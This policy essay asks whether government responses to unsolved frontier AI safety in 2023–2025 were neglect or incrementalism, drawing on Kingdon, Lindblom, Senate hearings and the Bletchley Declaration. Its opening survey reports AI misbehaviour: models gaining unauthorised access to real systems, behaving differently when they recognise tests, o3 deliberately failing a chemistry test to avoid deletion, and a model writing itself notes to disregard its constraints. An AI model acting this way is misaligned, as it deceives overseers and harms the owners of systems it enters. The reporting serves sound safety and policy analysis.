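# Government responses to unsolved frontier AI safety, 2023–2025: neglect or small steps?

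## What was the unsolved problem, and who could act on it?

Between 2023 and 2025, governments in North America, Europe and Asia adopted their first policies on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time. Meanwhile, researchers, including some who built the models, warned that nobody knew how to make such systems reliably safe. Governments set up testing institutes, collected promises from companies and wrote some reporting and testing duties into law, then repealed, narrowed or delayed some of these measures. This could be neglect, with officials setting aside a problem because they saw no solution to it. It could also fit incrementalism, the theory that policy on complex problems moves by small steps and is corrected through experience. Judging which reading is right requires knowing what the problem was and what each government could have done about it.

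### Frontier models

Older AI systems each did one job, but a general-purpose model can write, translate, program and answer questions. "Frontier" entered policy through a July 2023 white paper. Anderljung and Korinek (2024) recall in *Frontier AI Regulation* that they and their co-authors used the term for highly capable models that might threaten public safety. They had in mind models that could help someone acquire weapons of mass destruction, find vulnerabilities in safety-critical software, produce persuasive disinformation at scale or evade human control.

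Frontier AI is awkward to define in law because the frontier keeps moving. GPT-4, the OpenAI model that stood at the frontier in 2023, would be far behind it in 2026. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, therefore defines frontier AI by what it can do and sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power. A statute needs a clearer boundary than a report does, because companies have to know whether it applies to them.

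### Why alignment counts as unsolved

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says on its *Alignment* page that its team aims for models that "remain helpful, honest, and harmless". In January 2024 Anderljung and Korinek called reliable control of model behaviour "a largely unsolved technical problem". Unsolved here means that no known method works reliably. The laboratories do not make the much stronger claim that no such method can exist.

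Part of the difficulty comes from how developers train models. They first train a model to predict text. Then people or programs grade its outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces, so that highly graded outputs become more likely. Graders grade only the behaviour they see, so two models with different tendencies can earn the same grades, and nothing in the procedure favours the one the developers wanted.

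*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known example. Researchers rewarded a game-playing program for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right. As long as the coin stayed there, the score could not show whether the program was seeking the coin or just running right.

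Something similar may have happened at full scale in the summer of 2026. Anthropic was testing the hacking skills of Claude models with the usual safeguards deliberately off, and a misconfigured test environment left the models connected to the internet. In three incidents they gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its own operational security and two alignment faults: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The second fault is roughly what one would expect from training that rewards finished tasks.

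Testing catches some of this, but a passed test covers only the situations that the testers thought of. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it let some of its staff use a model built for long-running tasks, and they met new kinds of failure that its pre-release evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access while it built new evaluations.

Unlike bridges and aircraft, AI models can often detect that they are being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites work by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. In a 2025 study, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research trained models not to break rules covertly, and the rate of covert rule-breaking fell from around 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the models frequently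 recognised the tests as tests, and the researchers showed that this recognition itself lowered the rate. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure...*, some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models recognised they were being tested.

How much a model's awareness of being tested matters in practice was still in dispute in November 2026. Anthropic's internal measurements of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, linked this awareness to some concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, against 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objected that the company gave almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported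 a quick experiment, presented as tentative, on the publicly available version of the same model. In an environment that invites cheating, the model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when an added line stated that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the previous version's rate, from 57 to 53 percent.

By contrast, OpenAI's own comparison, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), found that all six models studied did worse on safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for made a large one. The correct objective and an incorrect one moved its success rate in opposite directions. A test score can therefore overstate or understate how safely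 a model behaves in real use, by an amount that differs from model to model, so we can't conclude that models generally behave well in tests and badly afterwards.

If a model's behaviour is an unreliable guide, researchers could try to look inside the model. They can see every one of its parameters, but have no ready explanation of what the numbers mean. Interpretability research tries to supply that explanation, and once aimed at a complete one. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's team has moved over the past year towards narrower work of immediate use, such as tracing the causes of a particular instance of misbehaviour. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering", as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, 2025) explained. These methods do produce results. In its tests of an earlier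 model, Mythos 5, Anthropic found internal signs that the model registered certain reckless actions as transgressions while carrying them out.

Another, easier way to see how a model reasons is to read its chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. This has been getting less useful. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

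### How matters stood in late 2026

There has been real progress, mostly on faults that can already be measured. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods reduced all ten and carried over to tests the agents had not trained on. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The study relied on a public benchmark to judge whether a fix worked. Harder tasks have no such benchmark, so flawed human judgment has to take its place.

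Day-to-day behaviour has improved as well. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. In section 4a of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report that accompanies a release), Anthropic rated the model its best aligned to date by a wide margin, but also the one likely to pose the greatest alignment-related risk. These judgements are compatible because a more capable model misbehaves less often but can do more damage when it does.

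By September, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing the summer's incidents in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI disclosed six cases of its own that month. In one, an unreleased model wrote instructions into its own notes to disregard its normal constraints, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026).

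OpenAI now measures alignment with fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people or programs try to provoke bad behaviour. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes where each method falls short. The company would like to produce safety cases, the structured arguments from evidence used in other safety-critical industries, before it continues any graded frontier training run. OpenAI calls them "an aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote of an "intellect we don't fully understand".

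### Dangerous-capability evaluations

Since nobody could certify a model as safe, governments and companies settled on the narrower question of what harm it could help someone do. Dangerous-capability evaluations test this. In O'Brien's examples, testers check how accurately a model answers questions about making biological agents, whether it can find a software flaw and write the code to exploit it, or whether it can copy itself across the internet unaided. Propensity evaluations instead measure what a model tends to do, such as whether it resists being switched off.

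The result matters when it meets a threshold set in advance. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be above the lower threshold and below the higher, "with some uncertainty", and released the general version with safeguards that block requests for help with such weapons. A frontier safety framework is a company's written policy connecting thresholds to safeguards. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025.

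A high score on such a test is strong evidence, but a low score is much weaker evidence because the testers may not have found the right way to ask, or the model may underperform. Anderljung and Korinek point out that after researchers gained wide access to GPT-3, it took nine months for anyone to discover that telling it to reason step by step made it markedly better. O'Brien describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 came across a note stating that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing set.

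### Training-compute thresholds

Evaluations need a finished or nearly finished model, and somebody has to decide which models to evaluate. Legislators wanted a number that a developer could know before training began, and they chose the quantity of computation. The usual estimate is:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a chunk of text, often a short word or part of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. The model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations.

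Training a model with 400 billion parameters (4×10^11) on 15 trillion tokens (1.5×10^13) takes about 6 × 4×10^11 × 1.5×10^13 = 3.6×10^25 operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but below the 10^26 in President Biden's executive order of 2023, so the developer would have had extra duties under the EU's rules but would not have had to report the model to the US government. A model of this size would reach the EU threshold with about 4.2 trillion training tokens and the American one with about 42 trillion.

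The tenfold gap is smaller than it looks. Anderljung and Korinek cite an estimate that the computation behind notable AI systems grew 4.2-fold a year, a rate at which it grows tenfold in about nineteen months. They also warn that computation is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. Computation as the formula measures it has since become a weaker proxy. Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including letting a model compute for longer before it answers. The formula does not count the computation a model uses when answering.

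### Who could act

Most of the leading developers are American. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, which gave the state's legislature unusual power over a global industry. The federal government had more power, since it could regulate the companies directly and restrict exports of the advanced chips that Chinese developers also depended on. But it had no law made for the purpose. Biden's order based its reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a statute about industrial supply. Anderljung and Korinek wrote that if a report had revealed a dangerous model about to be released, it was unclear what the government could have done to intervene.

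China had the other large group of developers, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Its government could give them orders and keep their products off the domestic market. It had no comparable power over the American companies, whose main chatbots were not sold in China.

The EU had few frontier developers of its own, the best known being France's Mistral, but it could influence foreign developers because they wanted to sell in its market. Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, supplies its models to Europe through an Irish subsidiary and keeps a compliance framework that covers both the EU's code of practice and California's transparency law.

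Britain had neither the market nor the companies, with the partial exception of Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American parent. It used its expertise and ability to convene to gain access to models that it had no legal power to demand. The access allowed substantive testing, and in August 2026 the British institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests.

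Governments elsewhere had less capacity to act. In 2026, Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that most were relatively well supplied with institutions but weaker in technical evaluation and in checking compliance.

### Timeline

- 21 July 2023: Seven American AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order with reporting requirements for the largest models.
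- 1–2 November 2023: Governments including the US and China sign the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, and Britain launches its AI Safety Institute.
- 21–22 May 2024: Sixteen companies sign safety commitments at the Seoul summit.
- 1 August 2024: The EU AI Act enters into force.
- 29 September 2024: California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a frontier AI safety bill.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's executive order.
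- February 2025: The Paris summit takes place, and Britain renames its institute the AI Security Institute.
- 2 August 2025: The EU's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply.
- 29 September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers.
- December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act.
- 30 July 2026: Anthropic reports that Claude models under test gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

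## What would count as neglect, and what as a small reversible step?

A government that sets up a small testing institute may be taking a careful first step on a problem it does not understand, or it may be trying to look busy while leaving the problem alone. We can't tell which from a list of measures, because both neglect and incrementalism can leave a thin record. But we would expect officials' aims, and what they did with whatever they learned, to differ between the two, and we can check both.

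### Why a problem without a solution may go nowhere

The neglect hypothesis is that policymakers leave aside problems they see no way to solve. It draws on a 1984 book by the American political scientist John Kingdon, who asked why officials take up some issues and ignore others. Kingdon distinguished conditions, such as bad weather, which people put up with, from problems, which they believe someone should do something about. A disaster or a change in a statistic such as the death rate can lead people to see a condition as a problem.

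Even then, policy may not change. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains Kingdon's view that major change needs three separate streams to come together during a brief "window of opportunity": attention to a problem, a supply of workable solutions, and politicians with a motive and an opportunity to act. Attention moves quickly and solutions take years to develop, so advocates usually prepare a proposal in advance and wait for a problem to attach it to. The proposal has to look technically feasible, affordable and acceptable to specialists, voters and elected officials. In 2023 nobody had a reliable method of aligning AI models, which would have been an excellent candidate for such a proposal.

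The lack of a solution may affect attention as well as action. Cairney and Zahariadis write that rising and sustained attention "may only occur when policymakers know that a solution already exists". Brief attention, such as a summit or a week of hearings, is compatible with neglect if officials then move on to an easier problem.

Kingdon's claim was more modest than the neglect hypothesis. He treated an available solution as one of the things that major change requires, and later scholars, whose work Signé (2026) reviews in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, have loosened even that requirement. Herweg and colleagues separated the window in which an issue reaches the agenda from a later one in which politicians adopt a policy. Øvald (2024) then argued that the earlier window produces a commitment to act but no finished proposal. If so, a government can publicly take up a problem that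 nobody knows how to solve, and neglect would appear later, as a commitment that officials never act on.

Åsa Knaggård added the "problem broker", someone who tries to persuade officials that a condition is a public problem without having to offer a remedy. Many of the researchers who warned about alignment fit that description. How they framed the warning could matter a good deal. Knaggård (2013), in *Framing the Problem*, argued that framing makes some policies possible and rules out others. Testing models is an obvious response if the problem is that a model might help someone build a biological weapon. It looks less adequate if the problem is that nobody can control the model, in which case research or a pause may seem more natural.

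Public alarm doesn't guarantee official attention either. Signé cites a 2024 study by Schiff, who found that social media discussion of AI preceded attention in the US Congress when it concerned the economy, but not ethics.

Governments also have ways of handling problems that they don't expect to solve. Peters (2005), in *The Problem of Policy Problems*, suggests that they can rely on procedure, such as regular reviews, and on instruments that are easy to revise. The US Federal Reserve, for example, meets regularly and adjusts monetary policy rather than trying to solve the economy once and for all. Peters includes both insoluble problems and those that only seem so, so the argument doesn't depend on alignment being unsolvable. The absence of a solution might therefore lead to neglect, or to the cautious, revisable measures that incrementalists expect.

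### Lindblom's method of small comparisons

The Yale political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that officials act on poorly understood problems all the time. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), he imagined an administrator responsible for inflation policy. By the textbook method, the administrator would list every relevant value, including full employment, business profit and the protection of small savings, and decide how much of one was worth giving up for more of another. The administrator would then list all possible policies, from strict central price control to a completely free market, compare them using economic theory, and choose the one that achieved the most value.

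Lindblom called this the root method, because it starts again from fundamentals every time. On a complex problem nobody can carry it out. Officials lack the information and the time, and people disagree about the values. What administrators really do he called the branch method, or successive limited comparisons. It goes roughly like this:

1. Choose a fairly simple goal, such as keeping prices level, and let only a few others complicate it.
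2. Consider the handful of policies that come to mind, most of them familiar and only slightly different from the present one.
3. Predict their effects from past experience with similar small steps, since no theory is precise enough.
4. Choose between the policies directly. The administrator never ranks price stability against employment in general, and only decides whether a little more of one is worth a little less of the other in the case at hand.
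5. Adopt a policy, see what happens and start again, expecting to have reached the goal only in part.

*Muddling Through*, a University of Utah teaching summary of Lindblom's article, includes his test of a good policy, which is that analysts agree on it even if they disagree about what it is for. Someone who fears that AI will escape human control and someone who fears that criminals will misuse it can both support a testing institute, even though they would probably never agree on a ranking of the risks.

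The branch method deliberately leaves out important outcomes, alternatives and values. According to *Assessing incrementalism*, Lindblom defended this by arguing that every important interest has a watchdog, so if one agency overlooks a group's interests, someone else in the political system will probably take them up.

The case for small steps is largely that officials can predict the effects of a small departure from a familiar policy better than those of a leap, and can often correct mistakes fairly quickly. The Utah summary therefore advises keeping future options open and building measures of success and review dates into the programme. The argument is much weaker where one error could be catastrophic. It also fails for projects that are worthless until complete. Peters gives the example of getting an astronaut only halfway to the Moon.

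Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, finds that Lindblom's criticism of the root method has held up, but the strategy he recommended instead has almost disappeared as a whole. Its parts, especially searching near the current position and adapting repeatedly, are thriving separately in fields such as computer science. Governments can also separate these parts, by taking small steps without adapting to what they learn from them.

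### Small politics and limited analysis

In a 1979 sequel, *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through*, Lindblom similarly distinguished incremental politics from incremental analysis. Incremental politics is political change by small steps, however officials decide on them. Incremental analysis is a way of thinking about policy using deliberate simplifications. In its simplest form, analysts consider only options close to the status quo. In a fuller form, which Lindblom called disjointed incrementalism, they also use trial and error, focus more on remedying ills than on reaching ideals, and leave much of the analysis to other participants in the dispute.

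A legislature may pass a small law because a blocking minority would accept nothing bigger. That is incremental politics, and it may involve no analysis. A weak AI law therefore shows that a government took a small step, but not that anyone intended to learn from it.

Lindblom used monetary policy to illustrate how policy steps differ in size. Changing the discount rate, the interest that a central bank charges on loans to commercial banks, is extremely incremental. The original decision to use the discount rate as a tool is moderately incremental. Founding the Federal Reserve System is less so, though Lindblom still counted it as incremental, and abolishing money is not incremental at all. He also pointed out that a rapid series of small steps can change more than an occasional big reform.

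Small steps don't automatically lead to good policy. In *The Limits of Policy Change*, Hayes is sympathetic to incrementalism because people are fallible, and thinks politics should ease social problems rather than try to solve them completely. But Hayes has also set out conditions for incrementalism to give defensible results. All or most of the affected interests need representation, political resources must be spread widely enough that no single group dominates, and the parties must be moderate and pragmatic enough to reach agreement.

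Frontier AI does not meet these conditions well. Developers hold much of the technical knowledge. Signé cites Khanal and colleagues (2025), who describe big technology companies as "super policy entrepreneurs" able to promote problems, supply solutions and lobby for them. People who might be harmed by a future model have no obvious watchdog. A government could therefore follow Lindblom's method correctly and still get a policy that mostly suits the companies.

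Large reform, the obvious alternative, also had problems. Hayes expects large reforms to last and work best when long experience has given people enough knowledge and a consensus on values, and in 2023 people had neither for frontier AI.

### Long stability and sudden change

In 1993, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones offered a rival description of policymaking, which they called punctuated equilibrium after a theory of evolution. Cairney (2011), in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, explains that most policies barely move for years because a small circle of officials and interest groups runs them. Its members share a view of the problem and present it as too dull or technical for outsiders. This arrangement, which Baumgartner and Jones called a policy monopoly, can collapse when outsiders promote a new image of the issue or take it to a more sympathetic institution, such as a court or another legislature.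 More people then get involved, and policy can change quickly and drastically.

Under both theories, we should expect small policy changes when an issue gets little attention. The theories differ on what happens when attention surges, as it did for AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If Baumgartner and Jones are right, at least some governments should then have made large policy changes, whereas if Lindblom is right, most steps should have stayed small.

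Punctuated equilibrium would not be refuted if no leap occurred. Signé notes Birkland's finding that a crisis doesn't automatically open a policy window, since much depends on whether organised groups are ready to use it. Three years is also a short time to test a theory about decades of stability. But a sweeping law, adopted during a burst of attention and then left alone, would fit punctuated equilibrium much better than incrementalism.

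### The five-question test

We can put the same questions to every measure, whichever government adopted it.

1. Is the measure aimed at the unsolved problem, that of making frontier models reliably safe? The answer depends on what the measure does, whatever the minister said when announcing it. Peters observes that advocates have to oversell a programme to get it adopted at all. A rule on labelling AI-generated pictures fails here, while funding for research into controlling models passes. Testing for dangerous capabilities passes less squarely, because it leaves open whether anyone can control the model.
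2. How far does it depart from existing policy? The comparison is with law and practice in the same jurisdiction the day before. New legal duties, new powers over companies, the number of companies affected and the money involved all count.
3. Who can undo it, and at what cost? An American president can revoke an executive order with a signature. Repealing a statute takes a legislative majority, and companies may by then have spent heavily on complying. A reversible step is one that a government can undo at modest legal, financial and political cost.
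4. Does it yield information? Test results and incident reports count if they reach somebody who can act on them. A form confirming that a company has filled in another form does not.
5. Did that information shape the next step? This requires some trace, such as a later decision that cites the findings, or a change that the findings supported and nothing else explains.

The answers lead to one of four verdicts. One is neglect, which applies to a government's whole record over a period. A record counts as neglect if officials knew of the problem and had some power to act, but either took no measure aimed at it or dropped existing measures without replacing them and without evidence that those measures had failed.

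A symbolic action is a measure that officials present as a response to the problem but that neither changes anyone's conduct nor yields information. Such measures are common in politics. Cairney and Zahariadis mention that sometimes "aimless policymakers just want to look busy and decisive".

An incremental measure is aimed at the problem, departs modestly from existing policy and is reversible. It also has some practical effect, either by changing what companies or officials do or by producing information. A measure that meets these conditions is incremental whatever the answer to the fifth question. That answer determines only whether the step was part of a process of learning or just a small piece of politics, a distinction Lindblom drew in 1979.

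A non-incremental measure is also aimed at the problem, but it departs sharply from existing policy or would be hard to undo. In a country that had never regulated AI, a law forbidding anyone to train a frontier model without a government licence would be a clear example. This threshold is lower than Lindblom's. He counted even the founding of the Federal Reserve as incremental, and by that standard almost anything a democracy was likely to do about AI would be incremental too.

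### Two invented measures

Suppose a country with no AI law takes two measures in the same month. It sets up a testing unit with 20 staff and a two-year budget, and three developers agree to let the unit examine new models for four weeks before release. The government also persuades ten developers to sign a charter promising that their models will remain safe and under human control. The charter sets no deadlines and requires no evidence.

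| Question | Testing unit | Charter |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at the problem? | Yes, it tests whether models deceive their users | In its wording only |
| Departure from existing policy? | Small: new staff and access, no legal duties | None in practice |
| Who can undo it? | The minister, by letting the budget run out | Any signatory, by ignoring it |
| Information? | Test reports | None |
| Effect on the next step? | Depends on how the ministry uses the reports | None possible |
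| Verdict | Incremental | Symbolic action |

Both measures are small and easy to undo, so size and reversibility alone would not distinguish them. The charter is symbolic because it commits nobody to any action and produces no new information. Its being voluntary matters little, since the developers' agreement with the testing unit is voluntary too. The charter would become incremental if it required its signatories to publish their test results every year.

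Suppose the unit finds in its first year that two of the three models behave better when they recognise a test, and that four weeks of access is too short to design tests they won't recognise. If the ministry cites this finding and negotiates twelve weeks, incrementalism is working as Lindblom described it. If the ministry instead renews the old terms without comment, the unit is still an incremental measure, but the government has not learned from it.

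A new government might also close the unit to save money. The closure would prove that the step was reversible, but it would not show whether the unit had worked. Outsiders could easily mistake abandoning the policy for correcting it.

### Two objections

One objection is that no fixed size makes a step "small". The mathematician Michael Dempster and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made this point in the title of their 1979 article, *On Change: Or, There Is No Magic Size for an Increment*. A duty to report test results to the government looks trivial compared with the regulation of medicines, but drastic compared with no regulation.

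Comparing each measure with what the same jurisdiction did before removes some of this ambiguity and lets us rank measures with reasonable confidence. In a country without AI rules, a duty to publish a safety policy is a smaller step than a duty to admit outside testers, which is smaller than a licensing system. But we can't tell from the ranking which steps count as small. People could reasonably disagree about a law with modest duties and enormous fines, and then the answers to the five questions are more informative than whether we call the law a small step.

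The other, more serious objection is that almost any record can be called incremental. A new institute can be called a step, a weakened bill a smaller step, a delay caution, and a repeal a correction. No outcome can support a theory that fits every possible outcome. Even in the study of government budgets, where the numbers are available, Berry complained in 1990 that incrementalism had "too many meanings for a single concept".

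The remedy is to decide in advance what would count against the theory. Evidence against it would include large first measures that are hard to undo, a series of small measures from which nobody could learn anything, and a government that received useful findings, ignored them and then changed course for unrelated reasons.

That last pattern will often be hard to establish because officials seldom record all their reasons. They may act on a finding they never cite, or cite one to support a decision they had already made. Citations are therefore weak evidence of whether officials learned anything, though the presence of one is somewhat better evidence than its absence. Whether evidence or ordinary politics moved a government has to be argued case by case.

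A series of small steps can even be a way to avoid correction. Signé describes research by Johannesson and Qvist on advocates who present a controversial proposal piece by piece, so that decision-makers commit to each part before they can see the whole. The series fails on the fifth question because the advocates chose the outcome at the start and nothing they learn along the way will change it. It looks like incrementalism only if judged by the size of its steps.

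## What were governments told, and did they accept it?

A government can only neglect a problem it knows about, so the neglect hypothesis needs evidence that someone told officials plainly that nobody had a reliable way to control advanced AI, and that the officials understood. Most of the evidence dates from 2023, when company executives and academics warned the US Senate, and the British government put the same warning in writing.

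### Warnings in Washington

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee for more regulation, saying that government intervention would be "critical to mitigate the risks" (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, IBM Ask Senate to Act on AI After Past Tech Failures*, 2023). The senators' opening remarks were mostly about more immediate dangers. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, listed disinformation, housing discrimination and voice cloning, and called the loss of huge numbers of jobs "perhaps the biggest nightmare". Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, conceded that Congress was not designed to deal with rapid change and said that the Senate's purpose was to slow things down (US Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

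Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). More than 350 people signed it, according to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023). They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world.

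The organisers deliberately kept the statement short. They explained in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might "open up discussion". Because it is so short, the statement gives no reason for the danger. It doesn't mention alignment or control, and someone worried only about terrorists with engineered viruses could have signed it sincerely. It is good evidence that the alarm came from inside the industry, but it does little to show that anyone had explained the technical problem to a government.

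OpenAI was much more specific on 5 July. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led its alignment work, believed that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, could arrive within the decade. "Currently, we don't have a solution" for controlling it, they wrote in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). The usual alignment method relied on human graders, who would not be able to judge the work of AI much smarter than themselves.

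The same announcement gave a new team four years and a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured so far. The team would build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as able as a human one, and use it to align more capable systems. To check the results, the team would deliberately train some misaligned models and see whether its tests detected them. OpenAI called this "a tractable machine learning problem". The announcement was also a job advertisement, and companies usually describe the work they are recruiting for as achievable, so its optimism is weaker evidence than its admission.

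Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Blumenthal's subcommittee much the same thing under oath on 25 July. Russell's written testimony, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), described a decade of research on how people could keep power "forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us". Researchers had long worried about giving a machine the wrong objective, but Russell told the senators that with large language models, "we don't even know what their objectives are".

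Russell compared this with nuclear power. As he recalled, designers once had to show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years. The standard had since tightened to once in 10 million years because engineers had come to understand their materials and designs. He said the corresponding understanding of AI was in its "infant stages".

The other two witnesses were Bengio and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Bengio said current methods were "not demonstrably safe" and asked governments to spend at least as much on protection as the world was spending on making AI more capable. He estimated that good regulation might cut the chance of a rogue AI by a factor of 100, but not to zero. Amodei talked mainly about biological weapons, where he expected serious danger in two to three years. He thought the risks from truly autonomous models were further off,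 though perhaps not by much. He warned about control indirectly, saying that developers could not easily find all of a model's bad behaviours without first releasing it widely, and that any regulation would be "a rubber stamp" until they could measure the risks.

The US Senate Judiciary Committee transcript *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024) shows that Blumenthal understood the problem. He spoke of a system that resists being turned off, and wanted a new agency to fund research into countermeasures as well as write rules. But the questions that followed were on other subjects. Blumenthal asked about threats to the 2024 election, and Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, asked about Google's stake in Anthropic. Amy Klobuchar asked about political deepfakes and telephone scams, and Marsha Blackburn about privacy and the livelihoods of musicians in Nashville.

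Blumenthal did not ask until the second round whether humans could develop countermeasures against "superhuman AI". Bengio recommended trying many approaches at once, "because we don't know how to really do this". Blumenthal did not expect the pause in development that some experts wanted, and he compared the industry to a gold rush.

This drift towards easier problems is roughly what the neglect hypothesis predicts. Attendance also fell, from 13 senators at the May hearing to five in July, according to the transcripts. But attendance is a crude measure of political attention. The head of the company behind ChatGPT attended the May hearing, while the July hearing began at three in the afternoon on a day when many members were flying back to Washington. The Senate was still discussing the subject in December, when its AI forum held a session on "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday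 Scenarios", for which Russell submitted *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023).

### Britain puts "unsolved" in writing

Until 2022, British policymakers mostly gave little weight to hypothetical risks from AI. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) trace this view to a House of Lords committee that considered superintelligent machines in 2018 and decided that the real risks were "far more mundane". In July 2022, a government policy paper still told regulators to concentrate on high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical ones. ChatGPT appeared that November and, according to Ritchie and colleagues, made people doubt that this approach was enough.

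In October 2023, shortly before the summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government published *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper on hypothetical concerns about advanced AI. It is the plainest official statement of the safety problem from the period. The paper says that preventing AI systems from pursuing unintended goals "is an unsolved research problem". Developers can't express a complex goal completely in code, so they have to teach it indirectly, and the model learns it only approximately. The paper also warns that existing methods "may not scale to highly advanced AI systems".

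The drafters described two ways in which people might lose control. In one, organisations gradually hand decisions to AI because it is cheaper or better, until taking them back becomes too difficult. This could happen even if no AI system seeks control. In the other, an AI system actively works to reduce human control, which requires both a disposition to do so and the ability to overcome countermeasures. The alignment problem mostly concerns the disposition. The drafters saw early signs of relevant abilities, such as manipulation and hacking, but none yet strong enough to pose a significant risk, and they called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

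The government did not officially have to accept its own paper, which is marked at the front as not being a policy position. A companion paper by the Government Office for Science carries a similar disclaimer. But on 26 October, in a speech published by the UK government as *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Rishi Sunak quoted the extinction statement in full and accepted that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely. He added that people need not be "losing sleep" over it and that some experts thought it would never happen.

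### What 28 countries and the EU signed

The Bletchley Declaration carried more weight than a discussion paper because governments themselves agreed to it, on 1 November 2023. The signatories included the US, China, India, Brazil and Nigeria. In the text, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they recognised that substantial risks might come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They attributed these risks partly to capabilities that nobody fully understood, and accepted that the harm could be catastrophic.

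The signatories described the problem as a lack of understanding and did not write that alignment was unsolved. This made research the natural response, and they mostly promised research: a shared scientific picture of the risks, tools for safety testing and an international network of researchers. Each country would make its own policies, and the signatories would meet again in 2024. The House of Lords Library later described such declarations as "non-statutory principles regarding loss of control", which is fair because the text obliged nobody to pass a law.

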